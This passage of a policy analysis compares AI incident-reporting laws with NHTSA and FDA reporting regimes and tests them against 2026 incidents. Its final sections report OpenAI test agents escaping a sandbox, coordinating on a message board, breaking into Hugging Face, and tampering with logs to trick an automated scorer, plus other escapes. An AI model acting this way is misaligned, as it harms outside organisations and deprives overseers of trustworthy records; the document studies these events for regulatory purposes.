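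NHTSA has also found omissions by comparing data, as it did with Honda. In July 2015, it told Fiat Chrysler about an apparent discrepancy in the company's early warning data. Fiat Chrysler investigated, found that it had left out many death and injury claims, and agreed that December to pay $70 million.

The AI laws give regulators few outside reports to compare with a developer's own. Hospitals and business customers have no duty to report a frontier model's incidents to California. Members of the public may report them, but the form described in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute calls for the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. An injured user can describe the injury but usually cannot know whether the developer had lost control of the model or whether someone had stolen its weights. People outside the company may also be unable to tell that a model has deceived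 its developer. Employees are the most likely source of reports on such cases, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation.

Subpoenas can fill in the details once someone has raised a suspicion, and California has already sent some to OpenAI. But they are a poor way to discover an incident nobody has heard of, and they produce only records that still exist.

Settlements can lead to wider checks. Honda's settlement required outside audits of its later reporting, so NHTSA could learn whether the company had fixed its system without waiting for another accident. But a regulator can demand such an audit only after it has caught the company failing to report.

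### Inspection powers

An inspector can find missing reports without a tip. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*, an inspection guide, tells inspectors to select a sample of complaints that the company did not report, along with records from another source, such as repair reports or returned goods. They look for deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that the company should have reported, and ask why it didn't. An adequate reason might be that the device was another manufacturer's. The guide cites quality rules that the FDA has since replaced, but the current part 803 still requires companies to keep the files inspectors need for this check.

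| Regime | Access to records and answers | Access to premises or models |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | May inspect and copy records, order written answers under oath and issue subpoenas | May enter and inspect factories and other premises |
| FDA, devices | May access, copy and verify event files at all reasonable times | May enter and inspect factories |
| SB 53 | No specific power; the Attorney General has general subpoena powers | None |
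| RAISE Act | No specific power, but the state office may be able to add duties by rule | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The Commission may demand documents and information | The Commission may evaluate a model, with access to its source code if needed |

The European Commission has an unusual power to evaluate AI models. It can do so when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, and it may appoint independent experts. An evaluation might show that a model is capable of deception, but the Commission would still need logs to find out whether the model had deceived anyone in the past. The Act's provisions on supervising providers of general-purpose models contain no power to search their offices.

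Under the New York State Legislature's text of the amended Act, a large developer's disclosure statement must name three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving inquiries. The state office can therefore direct questions to a named person, although the Act does not expressly require an answer. The Act also lets the office consider rules on information after a critical safety incident, which might include a duty to preserve evidence.

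A state that wanted to inspect AI companies would also have to respect the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated industries, but AI development is probably not yet one of them. A legislature could address this by letting developers challenge an inspection quickly in court and requiring them to preserve their records in the meantime.

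### Audits in Illinois and California

New York's bill originally required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315 does require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

How many missing reports these audits find will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who reads only the developer's procedures can confirm that the developer has a process for reporting incidents, but not that the process works. Sampling closed alerts, as FDA inspectors sample complaints, would be a better test, though random samples often miss rare events. Suppose a developer closed 20,000 alerts in a year without filing a report, and ten were reportable. An auditor who examines 200 at random has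 about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If good records let the auditor narrow the search to the 500 most serious alerts, and these include eight of the ten, examining 200 of the 500 at random raises the chance to about 98 percent.

Auditors also need a reason to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. If AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors have the same incentive to report favorably, although a reporting failure is harder to measure than pollution.

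In September 2026, California moved to regulate the people who check AI systems. Under SB 813, the state will certify "independent verification organizations" with enough expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend changes. AB 1405 sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for AI auditors. California's executive order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish application requirements for the verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and to begin carrying out AB 1405 by 1 December 2027.

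Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to submit to such a review, since the order asks the agency to advise on whether California should require one. The agency's recommendations were due on 16 November 2026. The order asks it to consider making large developers host verification organisations on site for periodic audits, and having outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. On-site auditors could see records that a company might delete before an annual visit. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation.

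### Cost, trade secrets and stored data

Companies object to the cost of keeping records, which seems small for cars. NHTSA estimated that complying with part 576 takes each vehicle and equipment maker about 40 hours a year, and according to the Federal Register, no commenter supplied figures on electronic storage costs. Tyre makers opposed any retention period longer than ten years, arguing that drivers replace about 80 percent of tyres within six years, which is a reason to vary the period by product.

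AI logs are much larger, but text is cheap to store. If a developer's agents run a million sessions a day and each produces a megabyte of logs, a year's logs come to 365,000 gigabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them costs about $7,300 a month. Finding the important sessions would cost far more. A company with over $500 million in revenue can afford the storage, but the objection is stronger for a small developer or a rule that requires staff to write up every alert.

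Trade secrets are a weaker objection to record retention than to publication, because retained records can stay inside the company. Inspections and audits do create some risk of leaks. The pool of experts is small, and people move between government, research and the companies. Since working on Ziosi and colleagues' study, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Confidentiality agreements and limits on changing jobs can reduce the risk of leaks, but strict limits would make auditors harder to recruit.

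A more serious problem is that stored logs can be stolen, and they may contain users' private conversations, instructions for making weapons, or descriptions of how a model evaded its safeguards. Deleting the logs removes this risk. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. Its duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

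A narrower retention rule could require developers to keep raw logs for a year. After that, they would have to keep only the logs linked to serious alerts and the records of their decisions on whether to report those alerts. The rule could apply first to developers' internal use of agents, where the logs contain few customer conversations.

Developers could also send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code computed from their contents. If anyone later altered the logs, the hash would no longer match, so the regulator could check for changes without storing the logs itself. A hash would not help the regulator detect events that the developer never logged, so the rule would also have to specify what an agent's log must contain.

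## Evidence on compliance and on what regulators do with reports

Records and fines improve safety only if companies report on time and regulators act on what they receive. The best evidence on timeliness comes from the FDA, which publishes millions of reports with their dates. Government auditors have examined how NHTSA uses its reports. Evidence that either agency's reporting system makes products safer is much weaker.

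### Late reports about drugs

Drug companies must send the FDA reports of serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. In July 2015 Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of how quickly companies send these reports. The sample was 1,613,079 reports from January 2004 to June 2014, according to Healio (2015). The researchers counted the days from when a company said it had received the information to when the FDA received the report.

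Drug manufacturers missed the deadline for 160,383 reports of serious adverse events to the FDA, or 9.9 percent of the total, according to *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* in The Pharmaceutical Journal. They were late with 11.7 percent of reports involving a patient's death and 9.3 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, and who had reported the event to the company. Karaca-Mandic (2015) gives the adjusted shares as about 12 and 9 percent in *Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA*.

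Companies may take longer to report deaths because they want to check the facts first. The rule does not allow extra time for this, since a company can send what it has and follow up later. Almost 3 percent of the reports involving a death took more than 180 days, and checking seems unlikely to explain delays that long.

The data cannot show why companies were late. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths to the FDA?* (Andrews, 2015) quotes Marinovic as saying that the rules may be unreasonable or the FDA's enforcement may be weak. Rita Redberg, the journal's editor, blamed enforcement, saying that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline. Her explanation is plausible because the FDA has no civil fine specifically for missing side-effect reports.

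The true rate of violations is probably higher than 9.9 percent. The FDA had sent some companies warning letters for recording a false date of receipt or for classing a serious event as not serious. A false date can make a late report appear on time, and misclassifying an event removes the report from the study's sample. The study also could not count reports that companies never filed. A company that files 95 urgent reports on time and hides five would appear to comply fully, while one that files all 100, five of them late, would have a compliance rate of 95 percent.

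### Late reports about devices

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, applied a similar method to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. They checked 4,432,548 reports against the ordinary 30-day deadline. The FDA received these reports from 3,028 manufacturers between 1 September 2019 and 31 December 2022.

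Manufacturers filed 71 percent of the reports on time, 4.5 percent after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* said that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but that total combines 600,497 reports known to be late with 685,094 that had no usable dates. The paper itself described these reports as "not demonstrably submitted to the FDA within the regulatory deadline", as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline* (2025). If the dates manufacturers gave for the other reports are correct, between 13.5 and 29 percent of all reports were late.

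| Event | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Device makers, unlike drug companies, were late less often when a patient had died. But MedTech Dive notes that many device reports misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the first row may omit some of the cases that companies handled worst. Reports on high-risk devices were late more often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent were late for the highest risk class and 6.9 percent for the lowest.

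The 30-day test is also lenient. Some events require a report within five working days, but MAUDE does not mark which ones, so the study had to count a five-day report as on time even if it arrived on day 29.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, Medtronic, Dentsply, Abbott and Boston Scientific had the most late reports, and the devices included infusion pumps and glucose monitors. This concentration should make enforcement easier, because the FDA could address much of the problem by dealing with a few companies. Everhart and colleagues proposed warning letters, follow-up enforcement and perhaps a public list of manufacturers with many late reports.

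Such a list can make a manufacturer that rereads its old service records and files the missing reports look worse than one that never rereads them. A BD spokesman told MedTech Dive that the company's late reports came from a review of two million service records, going back to 2018, which followed an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD had not been holding back complaints from customers, and without the review many of these reports would never have been filed. BD still failed to recognise reportable events in its own records when they happened. A fair list would separate reports that a company found in such a review from the rest.

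Delays in reporting can affect many patients. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

Reports filed on time may still be too incomplete to be useful. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports on devices that use AI and found that many lacked basic information. It describes the extent of the missing data as a significant concern, even apart from events that went unreported.

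### What NHTSA did with its data

The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General audits the department's agencies, including NHTSA. After GM's ignition-switch recall, the Secretary of Transportation asked the office to find out what NHTSA had known. By the time the office published *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

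The auditors found that NHTSA did little to check whether manufacturers' early warning data were complete. The agency could inspect their records but had never done so, and the director of its defects office said the office relied on the "honor system". Staff could also request the documents behind a manufacturer's figures, but they went from making about 23 requests a year between 2006 and 2009 to only four a year between 2010 and 2014, because their workload had grown. In November 2004 the office discovered that a major maker of recreational vehicles was not filing its death and injury data. It did nothing until September 2014, which suggests that its slow response to Honda may not have been an exception.

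The data NHTSA did receive were hard to compare. Manufacturers had 24 codes for classifying problems, while an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. One company could file a fault in an air-bag part inside a seat under "air bags", and another under "seats" or "electrical system". As a practice, NHTSA's analysts did not advise manufacturers on which code to use. Staff also said some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead.

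NHTSA ran statistical tests on the counts, but it had not worked out what the results would look like if no vehicle had a defect. If an analyst tests 2,000 combinations of car model and component and flags counts so high that each had only a 1% probability of arising by chance, about 20 combinations will be flagged even if all the cars are sound. An analyst who does not know this cannot tell whether 25 flags indicate defects or are mostly due to chance. The employees who interpreted the tests told the auditors that they had no background in statistics. One test gave different answers when they reran it on the same data, which it should not have done, and managers did not consider this a problem.

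The office relied mainly on drivers' complaints and received nearly 78,000 of them in 2014. One employee read them all, about 330 each working day, while spending roughly half his time on other duties. He passed about a tenth of the complaints to eight specialists.

Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled over a faulty ignition switch, though not all of the reports concerned the switch. In two of the field reports, GM employees described how a knee had knocked the key and shut off the engine. GM filed these two reports under different categories, one under "engine and engine cooling" and the other under "electrical".

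GM also sent NHTSA the Wisconsin state trooper's report linking the switch to the air bags' failure. GM had coded that crash as involving none of the listed systems. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report in 2007, but neither recorded the link. One of them, an air-bag investigator, attributed the failure to the time between the car's first and final impacts. In November 2007 the office considered investigating the air bags but decided against it, without documenting why. The employee who was supposed to keep monitoring the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

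The auditors did not assess whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so their findings do not excuse GM. The importance of one report among thousands is also easier to see once the cause is known. But seven years before the recall, NHTSA had a document that named the probable cause. Its officials admitted that they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy, and more reporting would not have solved that problem.

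California's Office of Emergency Services will probably receive far fewer reports than NHTSA, so volume is less likely to overwhelm it. It will still need people who can tell from a short description whether a developer has lost control of a model. SB 53 also gives the Office no power to order a developer to fix anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the study that led to the Act, predicted that existing authorities could often deal with the risks such reports uncover. For that to happen, the Office has to recognise which authority needs a report and pass it on. The Act allows the Office to pass reports on but does not require it to.

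### What NHTSA changed

Of the 2015 audit's 17 recommendations, 12 were closed by November 2016, but four that concerned early warning data were still open, according to a letter to the Senate from the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). NHTSA had also been slow to act on older advice. In February 2016, a follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had drawn up a training plan in response to a 2011 audit but had not carried it out.

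NHTSA has since adopted a five-stage process for finding and handling defects, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2023). Staff now score each potential defect by severity and frequency to decide which to investigate first. The 2023 audit also found that 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 missed NHTSA's own timeliness targets, as Global News reported. Those cases are too old to show how well the current process works.

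Congress also ordered NHTSA to study the early warning data. In *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), the agency concluded that reports on individual incidents, such as injury claims and copies of field reports, had been among the most effective parts of the system. Counts of consumer complaints and field reports had been the least effective, although manufacturers spent a lot of effort compiling them. Counts can reveal a trend, but NHTSA's experience suggests that a regulator collecting complaint counts from AI developers would also need details of the individual cases.

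The study proposed 24 changes, which NHTSA said it expected to pursue through rulemaking. One would have manufacturers send data on deaths, injuries and property damage monthly instead of quarterly. Another would require certain manufacturers to report every two months which safety issues they were evaluating internally. The second proposal matters more because it would let NHTSA ask about a problem while the manufacturer's committees were still discussing it.

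### Whether reporting leads to earlier recalls

A reporting duty makes products safer if it leads to recalls or repairs that would otherwise have come later or not at all. There is little causal evidence that it does. NHTSA said in 2015 that it had influenced the recall of an average of almost 9 million vehicles a year since 2000. That figure covers all of its work, not just the early warning data, and does not show how many of those vehicles manufacturers would have recalled anyway. The agency's 2023 ranking of its data relied on earlier reviews and discussions with industry, not on a comparison with what would have happened without the data. The only outside review of its tests on aggregate data, completed in 2008, was inconclusive about whether they worked.

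There is better evidence that recalls prevent accidents. Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated in 2011 that when a car model's recall rate rose by 10 percent, accidents involving that model fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percent. Early warning data therefore probably prevent some accidents if they lead to earlier recalls, but the study does not show whether they do.

The effect of penalties is just as hard to isolate. Manufacturers recalled nearly 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, a record at the time and the year in which GM paid its $35 million penalty. Fear of similar penalties may have contributed, but GM was also facing congressional hearings, lawsuits and a criminal investigation, and recalls of Takata air bags added many vehicles to the total.

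Comparing recalls before and after the TREAD Act would not isolate the effect of its reporting requirements either, because the Act also raised penalties and lengthened the period in which manufacturers must repair recalled vehicles for free.

NHTSA's 2009 change to its reporting threshold might allow a better test, because it exempted companies making between 500 and 5,000 light vehicles a year from filing the full data. If full reporting speeds up recalls, these companies should have become slower to issue recalls than larger ones after the change. But few companies are in that range, so even a careful comparison might miss a real effect.

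BD's review is more direct evidence that enforcement can increase reporting, if the company's account is right. An inspection led it to search its records, and the search produced many reports. The BMJ data cannot show whether any patient was safer as a result.

### The FDA's hidden device reports

A regulator can also receive reports on time and keep them where few people can see them. In the late 1990s the FDA began letting some manufacturers stop filing individual reports on device problems it considered well understood. Under this programme, called alternative summary reporting, a company sent the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter with one line for each event, though it still had to report deaths individually. The spreadsheets saved work for both sides, but the FDA did not put them in MAUDE, the database where doctors and researchers looked for evidence of faulty devices.

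In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed the scale of the programme in Kaiser Health News. Manufacturers had used it to report at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database, MAUDE, showed 84 injuries and malfunctions in 2016, while almost 10,000 malfunctions went into the hidden files. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have greatly underestimated how often staplers malfunctioned.

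The FDA ended the programme that year and in June released its files, which covered about 5.7 million incidents over two decades. It proposed stricter rules for staplers within weeks of Jewett's article and adopted them in 2021. The agency had already been reviewing stapler reports, so it might have acted without the article, but it had held much of the evidence for years.

The FDA could have simplified the reports without hiding them. Its current programme also accepts quarterly summaries, but only of malfunctions, and the agency publishes them in MAUDE. A regulator of AI incidents could do the same for common, minor events.

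### What the public can see

| Reports | Public access |
|---|---|
| NHTSA, defect notices | Published, with the manufacturer's chronology |
| NHTSA, early warning data | Death and injury incidents and counts of property damage claims; NHTSA withholds counts of complaints, warranty claims and field reports |
| NHTSA, crashes involving automated driving | Individual crashes, though companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details, including the narrative |
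| FDA, devices | Individual reports in MAUDE, without patients' identities |
| FDA, drugs | Data from individual reports, without patients' identities |
| SB 53 | No access to individual reports under the state's public records law; an annual summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor |
| RAISE Act | The state's freedom of information law protects trade secrets and records that another statute exempts |
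| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | No duty to publish incident reports; the Commission must protect trade secrets and security interests |

The FDA's databases are the most open. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* found 32.8 million drug reports on the agency's public dashboard in March 2026, including 2.9 million that involved a death. NHTSA decided in 2007 to withhold part of its early warning data, mainly because competitors could use the figures to learn about a manufacturer's quality and costs. Tyre makers argued that the TREAD Act itself kept all the data secret, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Public Citizen v. Rubber Manufacturers Association* (2008).

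Publishing reports lets outsiders check both the companies and the regulator. The studies of late drug and device reports were possible because the FDA releases the dates. Nobody outside the FDA could have studied the stapler spreadsheets in the same way. Publication also lets companies learn from each other's accidents. If one developer found that a model could easily disable a certain kind of monitoring software, other developers using similar software would want to know.

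But confidentiality can encourage companies to report by sparing them bad publicity. It can also protect safety and security, because an account of how a model got around a safeguard could help someone else do the same.

Raw reports can mislead because they don't establish what caused the harm, and also because they don't show how many people use the product. A glucose monitor with 1,000 reports may be safer than a rival with 50 if it has a hundred times as many users. These problems are good reasons to publish explanations and sales figures with the reports, but weaker reasons to keep the reports secret, since hiding the stapler reports did not make the public database any less misleading.

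SB 53's public records exemption covers incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and reports from employees the Act protects. But from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to Counsel Stack. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

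Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If the Office writes that a model controlling a warehouse injured two workers, the local press will probably be able to name the developer. The Office might prevent this by saying only that it reviewed one loss-of-control incident, but that would teach other developers almost nothing. It might work better for California to release a fuller account once the developer has fixed the problem, just as security researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish the details. SB 53 does not provide for this, although a developer can publish its own account.

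The Office or the Attorney General can also send a full report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The listed recipients do not expressly include regulators in other states or countries, so New York's office may learn of an incident only if the developer also reports it there. A copy that California sends to a federal agency would come under federal records law, which has different exemptions from California's.

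### Reports filed on AI so far

The reporting duties in California and the EU already apply, but neither law required the authorities to publish a count of incident reports during 2026. California's first official figures are due in 2027, when its annual reports begin. The European Commission can publish figures if it chooses. The New York and Illinois duties have not started, so no developer has yet had to file an incident report under either law.

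Some AI incidents are public because the developer or the victim announced them. An announcement does not show that the developer also filed a report, and no one can check with a public records request because the reports are exempt.

California's first count will be difficult to interpret. The Act calls for information on incidents the Office has "reviewed", so the count may leave out reports still awaiting review. It will also leave out any event that a developer decided was not a critical safety incident. Suppose the Office reports two incidents in the first year and eight in the second. The number of incidents may have quadrupled, or there may have been eight each year, with developers reporting only a quarter of them in the first. Device makers' reports show that the second explanation is realistic, since one inspection can lead a company to report a large batch of old cases.

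The Office could make its figures more useful by publishing how many reports it received, how many it judged not to be critical safety incidents, and how many involved a developer's internal use of a model. It could also publish the typical delay between an incident and the report. But it could not repeat the FDA studies, because California's form omits the date of discovery.

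## The AI incidents of 2026 tested against the laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and datasets. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, and OpenAI is large enough to face the law's fines. California officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

### The attack and when OpenAI learned of it

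OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got out on 8 July through a flaw in an internal service. They found login credentials that other people had left exposed online, exploited further weaknesses at Hugging Face and compromised parts of its infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal prototype, which did most of the damage.

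OpenAI gave agent transcripts to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the test's automated scorer into accepting those answers.

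OpenAI's report gives most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and decided the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut it down |
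| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown party's AI agent had attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own investigation |
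| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

California and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring played a larger part because the alert of 19 July led it to the credentials, though it still needed Hugging Face to confirm the connection.

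Whether OpenAI was slow depends on what counts as the incident. It could not have known about the Hugging Face compromise before 11 July, so it took nine days at most. But its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission almost eight weeks before the company made the connection. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. General Motors had a similar problem with its ignition switch, when employees in different departments each knew only some of the facts.

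No outside investigator has determined what OpenAI should have concluded or when it should have done so. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated.

OpenAI told more people than SB 53 would have required. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. A spokesperson said it had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations, including governments and universities, about its models' behaviour. But OpenAI decided what to put in its public accounts, and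 it generally withheld the names of affected organisations.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement goes through the Act's four categories of critical safety incident, but the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

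The category for model weights requires a death or bodily injury. There is no sign that the attack hurt anyone, so it would not have been reportable under this category even if the agents had reached the weights of an OpenAI model.

The category for catastrophic risks that have materialised comes closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. The Act's list of dangerous conduct includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But the reported damage was far below the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The Office could have argued that the attack was a small instance of a catastrophic risk, because similar agents might have broken into a hospital. It evidently did not read the Act that way, so it may also be reluctant to count the hypothetical chemical attack that kills 40 people.

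OpenAI lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, and California's Attorney General uses those words for this event and dozens of others. But the loss-of-control category does not apply, because it too requires a death or bodily injury.

The deception category is harder to rule out because it requires no harm. METR and Redwood described a large effort by the agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions, and OpenAI found that models had tried to erase or alter their outputs. The models' main target was the automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is cheating on a test, not subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that OpenAI relied on the scorer to check how its models had solved the task, and that its staff would need accurate logs to investigate.

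KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit that deception. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, and OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended.

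The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", and its technical report described it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. These descriptions would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the episode revealed no increase in the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. OpenAI could still reply that a break-in at a software platform falls far short of a billion dollars in damage.

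The Office's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the deception category leaves real doubt about it. Snow also spoke sixteen days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports, and SB 53 gave his office no specific power to demand the logs.

If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after 20 July. OpenAI had publicly announced the attack two weeks before that date, and the Act's short form would not have required it to tell the state anything new. A wider reporting duty would have been more useful for the earlier escapes, which nobody outside OpenAI knew about.

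Another part of SB 53 might still have produced a report. OpenAI said in July that it would take the results of its review to its internal safety committees. If the committees assessed the catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, OpenAI had to send the Office a summary in its next periodic filing. The public would not see that summary.

### The same attack under other rules

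The table applies several other rules to the Hugging Face attack. The results are hypothetical, except those for rules in force in July 2026.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | No, hypothetical | Probably not, for the same reasons as in California | 23 July if the deception category applied |
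| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Never took effect, hypothetical | Probably | 23 July, 72 hours after OpenAI made the connection |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Yes | Probably not | No fixed number of days |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| A rule modelled on the FDA's malfunction trigger | No, hypothetical | Depends on the type of harm covered | 25 June for the escape seen in May |

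New York's law also requires a model to have a link to the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would have that link if New Yorkers could use it, but the prototype would have it only if OpenAI had developed or run it partly in New York. The earlier text of the Act would have made reporting much more likely, because it listed unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failures of technical controls. It might have applied as early as 5 July, when agents had taken control of an internal OpenAI service but had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

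The best argument that the Hugging Face hack was a serious incident under the EU AI Act would be that it seriously harmed property, but this looks weak on the known facts. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks. Taking personal data could have raised a question about fundamental rights, but nothing reported suggests that the agents took any of significance.

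The voluntary Code of Practice fits better, because its signatories, including OpenAI, agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. OpenAI could argue that the Code did not cover a prototype it never intended to put on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI's remark about "other government authorities" neither confirms nor rules out a report to the EU's AI Office.

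A rule modelled on the FDA's malfunction trigger would require a company to report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to injure someone. The sandbox plainly failed, but a second break-in at a software platform would not be likely to injure anyone. If a legislature replaced injury with serious harm to outsiders, the result would change. The rule could then cover the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May, since a model that can reach the internet can reach other companies' computers.

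Under the FDA's 30-day deadline, a report on the observation of about 26 May would have been due on about 25 June, more than two weeks before agents compromised Hugging Face. A report on the 27 June alert would not have been due until 27 July, after the attack. An early report could have prompted a regulator to ask why the tests were continuing, or it might have gone unread, like the trooper's report that NHTSA received about GM's ignition switch.

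### How long disclosure took

The following dates come from several AI incidents in 2026. The delays are calculated, and are shown as ranges where a source gives only a month.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Public learned | Event to notice | Notice to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | About 26 May | 5 August, in outline | About 0 days | About 71 days |
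| OpenAI agents compromise Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 9 days from the start | 1 day |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unknown | Early September, from Reuters | Unknown | Unknown; about three months or more from the event |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown; 91 to 120 days from the earliest event |
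| OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox and contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September | Minutes | At most 5 days |

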